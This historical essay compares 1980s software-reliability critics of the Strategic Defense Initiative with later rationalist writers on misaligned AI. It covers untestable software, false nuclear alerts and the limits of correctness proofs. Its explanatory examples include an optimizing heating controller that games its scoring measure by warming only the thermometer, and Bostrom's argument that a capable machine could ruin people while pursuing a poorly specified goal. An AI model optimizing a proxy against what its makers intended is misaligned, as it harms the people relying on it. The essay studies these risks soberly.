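# Software Bugs and Misaligned Optimization as Two Accounts of Computer Danger

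## Two groups who warned about dangerous computers

Two groups have warned, about twenty years apart, that computers could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war or worse. The earlier group were computer scientists and engineers who, mainly in the 1980s, looked at the software that armies, hospitals and air traffic controllers were coming to depend on and concluded that nobody could trust it to work. They included David Parnas, Alan Borning, Brian Cantwell Smith and Nancy Leveson, and can be called the reliability critics. The later group formed from about 2000 around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. They are usually called rationalist writers because many of them published on LessWrong, a website mainly about how to reason well. They worried about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly a machine that works very well but pursues the wrong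 goal.

The rationalists seldom drew on the earlier reliability critics, and the surviving critics seldom took up the rationalists' arguments. Perhaps this was because they meant different things by danger: the critics meant a program that fails, and the rationalists meant a program that succeeds at something nobody wanted. But the two groups also worked in different decades, held different jobs and wrote for different readers. Any of these could have kept them apart even if their ideas had been the same, so it is unclear how much the difference in meaning explains.

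### Five terms and a heating system

Suppose the manufacturer of a central heating controller writes that the device should keep the thermometer in the hallway at 20 degrees from six in the morning until ten at night. This is the specification, a statement of what a system should do, separate from the program that does it. A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave differently from its specification. If the programmer forgot that the clocks go forward in March, so that the boiler starts an hour late from then on, the controller has a bug. An engineer can find it by comparing the boiler's behaviour with the specification, provided she thinks to test the controller on the right date.

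Now suppose the program has no bugs. The hallway is next to the kitchen, so the oven warms the thermometer every evening, the boiler stays off, and the children upstairs go to bed in the cold. This is a specification error, which means the specification doesn't match what people wanted. Comparing the program with the specification won't reveal the error, because the program meets the specification perfectly.

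The manufacturer's next model replaces the fixed rule with a search. It tries thousands of combinations of boiler, pump and valve settings in a simulation of the house and uses whichever scores highest on a measure the manufacturer chose. Here, the score rises with the number of minutes the thermometer stays at 20 degrees and falls with the amount of gas used. A system that searches possible actions or designs for those that score highest on some measure is called an optimizer. One winter, the highest-scoring settings shut the valve of every radiator except the one under the thermometer, which saves gas but leaves the rest of the house freezing. The makers wanted the system to keep the family warm with little gas, but it pursued only a warm thermometer with little gas. This difference between the goal a system pursues and the goal its makers intended is called misalignment.

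The second controller's failure is partly another specification error, since the manufacturer again wrote down the wrong thing, but it depends less on luck. With the old device, the family froze because of where the oven happened to stand. The new one will exploit any gap between the thermometer reading and the family's comfort that saves gas and that its search can find, and a better search will find more of them.

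People in the field also use "alignment" more loosely than defined here. In their history of the subject in *The Era of Global Risk* (edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone call an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, even the forgotten clock change would be a failure of alignment, because a family that wakes up cold is not getting what it values. The narrower definition, based on goals, distinguishes the bug from the misaligned optimizer. Without that distinction, we could hardly ask whether the two groups were talking about the same thing.

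### The reliability critics

At the start of the 1980s, the United States relied on computers to detect a missile attack, and its leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to believe a warning. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, a California laboratory where people could work on computers without military money, set up a mailing list for colleagues who feared a nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, a computerized air defence system. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) used archives and interviews with seven members to reconstruct what happened next. People from Stanford and nearby companies joined. The group chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organization in early 1983, with Smith as its first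 president.

CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. The computer professionals likewise spoke about what they knew from work. Other peace groups questioned the ethics of the arms race, but CPSR, according to Finn and DuPont, stood out by questioning whether the computers were reliable. In an early public statement, CPSR said its members believed that a computer failure or a human error could start a nuclear war by accident.

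On 23 March 1983 the president gave them a much larger target when he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, asked the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons for the means of making them "impotent and obsolete", by intercepting missiles before they reached American or allied soil. He acknowledged that the task was formidable and might take until the end of the century or longer. He did not mention computers, but the system would have to respond to an attack almost instantly, so software would have to run it. Cost estimates at the time ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion; the programme spent about $22 billion over eight years. Parnas, then at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the programme on computing, because he had concluded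 that nobody could write trustworthy software for this purpose.

In the same year as Reagan's speech, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. It paid for AI research, with an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a management system for a carrier battle group as its first applications. CPSR opposed this programme too, so the reliability critics were concerned with AI from early on. The group's closing notice, the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, gives opposition to military AI as the reason for the group's launch in 1981. That cannot be right, because the AI programme began two years later. Finn and DuPont's account, in which the group's first concern was nuclear war in general, is more believable.

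CPSR had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members at its height in 1988 and 1989. As the Cold War ended, it shifted much of its work to online civil liberties, and its membership shrank. It dissolved in 2013.

The reliability critics' other meeting place was the Risks Forum, an electronic newsletter on the dangers of computers to the public. Some council members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, wanted the ACM to condemn SDI as too risky, but the rest of the council refused. According to Garfinkel's 1993 magazine profile *The Dean of Disaster*, the ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, compromised by asking Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, to start the forum as a public discussion of the risks of computing in general. The first issue appeared on 1 August 1985. In 1993 Neumann guessed that perhaps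 100,000 people read it, but said he had no way of knowing.

Neumann (1986), in *RISKS-1.46*, listed everything that had appeared in the first volume. Messages about SDI appear alongside messages about a broken weather buoy, pharmacy software, false arrests and a bank's $32 billion overdraft. Jim Horning, a regular contributor, connected the overdraft to SDI in the headline "Can Bank of New York Bank on Star Wars?" The reliability critics saw the missile shield as an extreme case of a familiar problem, and they treated smaller failures at banks and hospitals as evidence about the shield.

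They disagreed about what was wrong with the shield. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a well-known critic of his own field, attacked SDI in the forum as another step in the arms race and looked for solutions outside technology. Parnas answered within a day or so, in a message that Neumann (1985) printed in *RISKS-1.6*. He accepted much of what Weizenbaum had written, but argued that there would be nothing wrong with making missiles obsolete and that everyone should want a shield that worked. He argued that SDI was destabilizing because it could not reach its goal. A few days later another contributor, Jeffrey Mogul, explained why he opposed even a reliable SDI.

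CPSR's members had the same argument among themselves. Lucy Suchman, one of its founders, led discussions on whether they should say that automating war was wrong or only that it was not feasible, and Smith pressed for the technical case. Critics who made only the technical case would have no objection left if the weapons turned out to work.

The forum also published contributors who were not critics. In *The risks of not using computers*, John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, complained that a forum on the risks of technology has a built-in bias, because it takes imagination to think of the harm from not using a technology. His example was a murderer who was still at large because someone had delayed linking the police computers.

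### The rationalist writers

The second group came out of the transhumanist email lists of the 1990s, of which the Extropians list was the best known. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on these lists, where a favourite subject was the singularity, a moment when machines would improve themselves so fast that nobody could foresee what would come next.

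People disagreed about whether to welcome the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay popularized the term, thought it might end in humanity's physical extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to keep control and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe, advanced AI, which he called Friendly AI, because of the enormous good it could do. Over the following years, the institute turned from building such a system to studying how it might go wrong. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in their chapter of a book edited by Beard and colleagues, call the exact date of this change unclear, but Yudkowsky has since described most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete. The institute took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),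 at the turn of 2013.

LessWrong came later than the institute and covered many topics besides AI. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote long series of essays about reasoning and its common errors on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he started LessWrong, where readers could post their own essays. A reader who came for the advice on probability would soon come across AI too.

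Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival, including advanced AI. The institute closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of the previous decade, chiefly that a machine far more capable than people could ruin them while pursuing almost any goal its makers had not specified very carefully. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and many people outside the mailing lists learned of the problem from it.

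The rationalist writers also disagreed with one another. Hanson spent part of 2008 arguing against Yudkowsky on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many firms and machines. "The rationalist view" of AI is therefore a simplification, as is "the reliability critics' view" of software. The members of each group shared a sense of where the danger lay, but little else can safely be said of all of them.

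The groups also differed in what they could examine. Parnas and his colleagues were judging projects that had budgets, contractors and planning documents they could read. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about machines that nobody knew how to build, so they had to argue from what any very capable system would be likely to do, whoever made it and however it worked.

### Norbert Wiener, claimed by both

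Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was a forerunner of both groups. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used the game-playing programs of the day as his example. A program that learned checkers from its own record could beat the man who had written it after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that machines can escape their makers' control without being more intelligent than they are, if they act faster than people can follow. People may then not understand what a machine is doing, and so not know to turn it off, until the damage is done.

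He then imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might well win on points at the cost of everything its makers cared about, including national survival. In his peacetime example, a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In both cases the machine works correctly, but the purpose people gave it is not quite the one they had in mind.

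Wiener's example of a war machine includes both groups' worries. Nobody can test the machine under the conditions in which it must work, an objection the reliability critics would later make to SDI. The machine might also score well on the wrong measure, which is the danger the rationalist writers would later see in AI. Wiener argued that the first problem leads to the second. Because real experience is not available, the makers must use a substitute, and the wrong goal comes from that substitute.

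CPSR named its annual award for social responsibility after Norbert Wiener. Parnas received the first award in 1987, Weizenbaum the second, and Neumann received it in 1997. The last award went to Gary Chapman, CPSR's first executive director, in 2013, three years after his death. The Public Sphere Project's announcement quoted Wiener's 1960 article, but not the part about the machine. In the quoted passage, Wiener says that a scientist must keep re-examining the belief that his work serves human ends and use all his imagination to see where it may lead.

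A LessWrong post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* noted that parts of the same article overlap strongly with the site's discussions of AI risk. It quoted the war game and then the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The war game excerpt begins at the sentence about the rules for victory and omits the sentences just before it, in which Wiener explained why nobody could train the machine on a real war.

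## How errors in software that cannot be tested lead to disaster

When Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel on 28 June 1985, he sent eight short essays with his letter. He published them together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which is probably the best-known statement of the reliability critics' case. In the first essay, which is hardly about missiles, he tried to explain why software fails so much more often than the other things engineers make, even when the programmers are very good.

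### Why passing a test proves so little

Most older branches of engineering deal with continuous quantities. If a beam bends a little under nine tonnes and slightly more under eleven, an engineer knows roughly how it will behave under any load in between, because a small change in load causes only a small change in bending.

Programs move between separate states, so two almost identical inputs can have completely different results. Suppose a program records incoming missiles in a table with room for 2,000 entries, and the programmer forgot to specify what should happen when the table is full. The program tracks up to 2,000 missiles correctly, but when one more appears, it may overwrite the first missile's record or stop altogether. Tests with ten missiles, or even 1,500, would not have revealed the error.

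Engineers had built machines with separate states before computers, but Parnas pointed out that those machines had so few states that people could test every one. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but it consists mostly of copies of a few small circuits, each of which a manufacturer can test completely. Software seldom has this repetitive structure. Even a tiny program that reads two whole numbers, each 32 binary digits long, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying a million of them every second would take more than 580,000 years. A real program also stores information about earlier inputs, so the order of inputs matters too.

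Programmers can make fewer mistakes by dividing a program into small parts and analysing them one at a time. Parnas was a leading advocate of this method, and in 1977 two US Navy laboratories asked him to demonstrate it by building a second version of an existing Navy program. The plan allowed two to four years, but the work was still going on eight years later. By then he had concluded that his methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither.

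Most software works well enough because people keep repairing it. Companies release a program when testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and users then find more. Parnas had heard of programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software at sea, and of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. In his view, software became reliable only through such repairs. If so, a program that has never been in real use has not been fully corrected.

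In a military system, untested states are likely to occur in a crisis, when there are more messages, more targets and more broken equipment than usual. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a master's thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain, gives the example of a worldwide military communications network that handled routine traffic well. When an exercise connected additional regional centres to it, its performance fell sharply.

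### Two false alerts

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, studied what happens when computers that warn of a nuclear attack go wrong. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) described two American cases in detail.

On 9 November 1979, staff at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a computer. Someone had mistakenly connected that computer to the live warning system. The resulting alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the United States and Canada.

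The other alert began at 1.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, while a display at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. About 100 B-52 crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three centres conferred. The indications followed no logical pattern and differed between centres, and the officers cancelled the alert three minutes and twelve seconds after it began. NORAD left the equipment as it was in the hope that the fault would recur, which it did three days later.

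Engineers traced the fault to one failed chip in a communications computer. To check that its lines were working, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as attack warnings, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. The designers had not used any of the standard methods for detecting a corrupted message.

Human error caused the first alert, and a hardware failure combined with bad design caused the second. Neither was strictly a software bug, so the alerts are weak evidence about how often programs go wrong. They are better evidence of how far a small fault can spread and how little time people have to recognize it. The officers did recognize it, and Borning himself thought the United States had been nowhere near starting a war. NORAD's procedures also required an independent system, such as radar, to confirm any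 attack.

He was more worried about the same fault occurring during a tense week. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One American general reportedly feared that the reports together might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. These errors, none of them caused by a computer, show how unrelated mistakes can look like a pattern to people who are expecting an attack.

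Borning feared that alerts on each side could set off alerts on the other. As far as the public knew, nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet systems with both sides on high alert, and creating those conditions for a test would have been insane. Even without a crisis, there was little time to catch an error. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and American radar would detect it only about halfway through its flight. Strategists were also considering launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before the enemy's had landed, which would leave even less time to discover that a chip had failed.

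### Parnas's case against the shield

A warning system runs every day, so its operators can learn from false alarms, but the missile shield's software would have had no comparable use before its first battle. It would have had to detect missiles as they rose, predict their paths, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether each shot had worked.

Parnas argued that the designers of the Strategic Defense Initiative's software could not know in advance what its targets would be like. A program that controls weapons relies on assumptions about its targets to recognize them and to filter out noise from its sensors. The Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys, even on the day of the attack, and a program built on the old assumptions might then have subtle but fatal errors.

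Nobody could test the complete system under realistic conditions, either. Parnas wrote that even a minor change to military aircraft software required extensive tests on the ground and then in the air, where pilots could come close to the conditions of battle, and that bugs still appeared in combat. The shield's first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would end in about an hour, too soon for programmers to find and correct an error.

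The usual protection against a broken part is a spare, but Parnas had seen software handle broken parts well only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. The missile shield met none of these conditions. An enemy might attack the satellites and jam the links between them, so many parts could fail together. Nobody could predict how many computers would survive or how many targets they would have to handle.

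Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." He did not say that the shield was certain to fail. The programme might conceivably have produced one that worked, but its owners would have had no good reason to believe that it did. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reconstructs the argument from a debate that CPSR held at MIT in 1985, where Parnas described the confidence he had in mind as what a driver feels when turning the ignition key. He also said there that his argument did not depend on the size of the program, although much of the public dispute was about size. One official study expected 6 to 10 million instructions, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million.

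### How long a test would have to run

Even where realistic tests are possible, they may take too long. Suppose a program runs in the conditions for which its makers built it, and fails on average r times an hour. The program itself has nothing random about it, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do as well. The chance that it will run for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). If testers see no failures in that time, they can rule out a failure rate of r or worse with confidence C once this chance has fallen to 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

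T = −ln(1 − C) / r

For systems on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls, engineers have often asked for a failure rate of around one per billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that software meets this target, a test must run for about three times that long, or 3 billion hours, without a single failure. This would take one copy of the software about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

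In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years, on average, before one of them failed, and such equipment is rarely cheap enough to run more than ten.

Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, which was to plot how a program improves as people remove bugs and then extend the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Extending that line, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The later bugs would be so rare that finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years. The best of the six programs they considered would still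 have needed tens of thousands of years, even if the trend continued perfectly. Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test. About 16 months would be enough for a program that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, but aircraft controls process ten or more inputs a second.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose testers know nothing about a program's failure rate before it runs for t hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing that initial ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another. Engineers have since largely accepted this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international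 safety standard IEC 61508 recognizes that showing very high reliability by statistical testing is very difficult.

These calculations do not rule out the missile shield, though, because it did not have to be nearly so reliable. If the government had accepted a 90% chance that the software would work, 29 realistic battles in a row without a failure would have been enough to show it with 95% confidence, but no realistic battles were available. The calculations also assume that the test resembles real use, and Parnas objected that no test of the shield could. They are a stronger argument against warning systems, which must run for decades without one disastrous mistake, but even there a failure rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a crisis.

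### Programs that fail together

Writing several versions of a program seems to avoid the need for the long tests. Suppose three teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer accepts any answer that at least two of the programs give. If each program fails once in 10,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in 100 million runs. Testers could then show that the combined system was highly reliable by showing only that each program was fairly reliable.

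The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one program's failure raises the chance that another will fail on the same input to 1%, joint failures become about a hundred times more common. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from a single specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. The versions were good, and six of them never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs, far more than independent failures would have produced. Programmers working separately had found the same parts of the problem hard and made mistakes there.

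The programs were small and the programmers were students, so the numbers may not carry over to professional work. The experiment showed that engineers cannot calculate the chance that versions fail together by simply multiplying their failure rates, though a vote among three programs can still be safer than one program alone. Butler and Finelli added that experiments cannot establish independence at the level these systems require, because testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, and measuring such rare failures takes far too long.

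Redundancy can even create errors. In a shorter version of his article, Borning described the first launch of the space shuttle, which had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A programmer's correction to an earlier timing bug left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not be synchronized when the crew switched them on. They failed to synchronize on launch day, and NASA postponed the flight, an option that a missile shield would not have during an attack.

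### McCarthy's objections

The Pentagon had been paying Parnas and eight other scientists $1,000 a day for their advice, and newspapers reported his departure. The *New York Times* headline, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), stated his conclusion more strongly than most of the essays did. John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who had complained that the Risks Forum was biased against technology, kept a copy of the article in his computer files.

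Less than three weeks later, McCarthy (1985) wrote in a letter that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. His main example was the telephone network. He wrote that AT&T's switching program had 50 million lines of code, several times what the shield was expected to need, and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for the shield. Yet it had worked well from the moment the company turned it on. He added that many programs deal with emergencies too dangerous to stage for a test. Programmers could prove mathematically that parts of such a program were correct, and simulate battles more demanding than any real attack.

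The telephone comparison addresses the size of the software, but Parnas's argument was not about size. Nobody designs telephone calls to defeat the exchange, and engineers can watch millions of ordinary calls before and after they install new software. McCarthy's point about emergencies is better, since people do rely on the safety systems of nuclear power stations without causing a meltdown to test them. But an enemy might change its decoys to outwit the software, while the physics of a reactor stays the same. A simulated battle can include more missiles than a real one, but only the tricks that its programmers have thought of. The mathematical proofs that Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines.

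McCarthy also drafted a public statement, *Statement on SDI* (1985), which he seems not to have finished. In it he accused his colleagues of wishful thinking and argued that software had caused far fewer failures in the space program than hardware had. If so, the government could afford to spend much more on software than it usually did. He admitted that his claim about failures was an impression from reading the newspapers, and he listed questions that a survey should answer, such as what share of past failures had come from bugs. The proposal was reasonable, but the survey would have counted failures in systems that engineers had been able to test and repair.

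McCarthy's charge of political motives may fit some other critics, but it does not fit Parnas, who had spent years consulting on military projects and had not objected to such work before. McCarthy was also right that no principle of computer science proves a program like this impossible to write. Parnas's narrower claim, that nobody could have good reason to trust it, does not depend on such a principle.

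### A shield made of independent parts

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a more careful answer. It met for 17 days that summer, chaired by the computer scientist Danny Cohen, and reported in December. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted much of Parnas's case, including that software of this size would certainly contain errors and could never be tested at full scale short of a war. The group harshly criticized the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later for less than 5% of the cost. It doubted that anybody could build or test the systems they had proposed.

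The panel blamed the design and thought a different one could succeed. The contractors wanted every part of the shield to share one complete picture of the battle. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own, in a loose chain of command like an army's. Its members simulated an extreme version in which each weapon chose its targets using only its own sensors. Some weapons would shoot at the same missile, but the shield would need only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated one. In return, the software would be much simpler, and an error in one group would not spread to the others.

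The panel also thought this design solved the testing problem. It pointed out that planners trusted the American missile force even though nobody had ever tested the whole force at once. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's. Likewise, if engineers tested one battle group and it worked, they could infer that the others would too.

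Bowyer, who taught the MIT debate to computing students, thought that Parnas had clearly won it. He summarized the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Charles Seitz, a panel member, replying "We can build it." This summary is a little unfair to the panel, whose written report covers testing at length. The panel's proposal also weakens one of Parnas's objections, because smaller programs with fewer connections have fewer hidden interactions and engineers can examine them more thoroughly.

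But testing one battle group shows how the whole shield would perform only if the groups fail independently, and they could fail together in ways that missiles usually do not. If they all ran the same program, a decoy that fooled one would fool them all. The panel hoped that different manufacturers would supply different software and so avoid repeating one another's errors. A few weeks later, Knight and Leveson published evidence that programmers working separately often make the same errors. Testing even a single group would also require a realistic attack, and the people designing that attack knew no more about Soviet decoys than anyone else. The panel conceded that one valuable form of coordination, keeping too many warheads from reaching the same area, would be hard to test except by simulation.

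In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would cause the SDI missile shield to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported the finding and rejected it in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

Part of the disagreement was about what the shield was for. As Adams noted, Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether it could make nuclear missiles obsolete, while Cohen thought that any progress towards a defence would be a major accomplishment. His panel wanted early versions, which it did not expect to be nearly perfect, to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure that an attack would succeed. This could work even if the Americans did not trust their own software, as long as the Soviet Union could not count on it failing. Donald Rumsfeld, the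 defence secretary, argued similarly in 2001 that even a faulty missile defence would make an enemy hesitate. An unreliable shield becomes a disaster when its owners forget that it may fail and stake their safety on it, for example by giving up other deterrents or taking risks they would otherwise avoid.

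## Correct programs that do the wrong thing

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, prepared *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for an international congress of doctors opposed to nuclear war. The congress opened in Budapest on 28 June 1985, the day Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel. The paper was about a danger that would remain even if programmers stopped making mistakes, and it began with an alert from 25 years earlier.

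On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. According to Borning, who used the same case, the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9%. The officers conferring about the warning doubted it because the equipment was new, relations with Moscow were not particularly tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflecting off the rising moon. When people first recognized the problem, they tried to override the system but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

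The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 came from a misplaced test tape and a broken chip. At Thule, by Smith's account, the program did what its designers had meant it to do with that kind of radar echo. They had not considered that the moon could produce one, so this was a specification error rather than a bug.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Over the previous ten years the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. General Electric hoped to use it on washing machines, because one serious bug in the machines' software could wipe out the profit on them. Smith argued that even if programmers could prove that the systems controlling nuclear weapons were correct, people could not sleep more easily.

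A proof of correctness shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification. In Smith's main example, a programmer wants to factor numbers. She writes this specification: given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Her program tries pairs of numbers in turn until one works, and she proves that the program meets the specification. Then she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program returns 1 and C for any number she enters, and the proof is still valid because 1 × C equals C.

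She had forgotten to exclude 1, so she adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1. The next version of the program might return −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but is as useless as the first answer. Smith's example ends there, but if the programmer then requires both numbers to be greater than 1, no answer exists for 13 or any other prime, and she must decide what the program should do when it receives one.

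Let P be the set of everything the program can do, S the set of everything the specification allows, and W the set of everything the users would accept. A proof of correctness establishes that P ⊆ S, so the program never does anything the specification forbids. The users need P ⊆ W, which would follow from the proof if S ⊆ W were also true, meaning that the specification allows nothing they would reject. In the factoring example, the pair (1, 14) is in S but not in W. The programmer can prove things about P and S because she has written both in a formal language, but she can't do the same for W because nobody has written it down.

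When a proof fails, the error may be in the program or the specification. Smith pointed out that specifications are often as long and complicated as programs and contain the same kinds of mistakes, so in practice people adjust both until they agree. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call such agreement correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead. Borning made the same suggestion. Smith still saw some use in the proofs, because a programmer attempting one has to spell out her assumptions in full and often discovers errors as she does so.

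### Models that leave out the moon

A more careful specification would have fixed the factoring program. Smith argued that careful specification is not enough once a program acts on the physical world, because its designers must first decide which features of the world to represent. Someone who designs a system to administer drugs might assume that a patient absorbs a drug in proportion to body weight or surface area, and will ignore the patient's taste in music. Traffic lights that rely on metal detectors under the road often fail to respond to bicycles, which contain too little iron. Smith had seen a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because it was slower than the vehicles the designers had in mind.

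Smith called each of these simplified pictures a model. A model has to leave things out, since nobody could calculate with every detail of a hospital ward or a road junction. But the drug enters a real patient, who has all the properties the designers ignored. Whether the omissions matter depends on how the model relates to the world, and Smith said that no theory of this relation existed. Model theory, a precise branch of logic, covers how a description or a program relates to a model, but not how well the model fits anything outside it.

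A program and its specification are normally based on the same model, so proving that they agree cannot reveal what the model omits. If the designers of the Thule system had written a formal specification and proved that the program met it, both would have omitted the moon. Smith thought that simulations had the same weakness, because a simulated battle takes place inside a model. The objection to McCarthy's simulated battles therefore holds even if no enemy invents new decoys.

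Smith's refrigerator contract shows how much a specification leaves out, even for a familiar object. A buyer ordering refrigerators from an outside supplier wants a contract precise enough that anything meeting it would be satisfactory. The contract might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100. The supplier could meet all four requirements with a cold plastic bag. The contract also doesn't require the refrigerator to weigh less than a ton, or forbid it from flinging projectiles across the kitchen when somebody opens the door.

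The same contract is also too strict. If a customer unplugs the refrigerator, runs it upside down or puts a working toaster inside, the temperature will leave the permitted range, but nobody would blame the supplier. To exclude such complaints, the contract would have to describe proper use, and that description would be incomplete too. People manage with incomplete contracts because they interpret them with common sense, which programs in 1985 did not have.

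Borning gave further examples from real projects. The Gemini V spacecraft landed a hundred miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had implicitly ignored the earth's motion around the sun. In 1979, five nuclear reactors shut down after an error was found in a program that predicted how well they would survive an earthquake. One part of the program added positive and negative numbers, which partly cancelled out, when it should have added their absolute values. Borning listed this among errors of specification, but it would have been an ordinary bug if the specification had asked for absolute values and the programmer had missed it. The wrong answer would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the specification.

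### Whose intention counts

So far, W has stood for what the users would accept, which assumes that they all agree and know what they want. Smith doubted this too. Suppose the people want peace. The president thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals, and the computer companies receive an order for equipment that responds to six kinds of radar pattern. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire.

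The technician's program may do exactly what he intended, and each person above him may get exactly what they ordered, yet the result may not bring peace. Smith asked whose intention matters if a correct program is one that does what was intended. He suggested that it might be the technician's, or what people with twenty years of historical detachment would say should have been intended. Borning wrote, in almost the same words, that reliability extends to "what we should have intended, had we only known."

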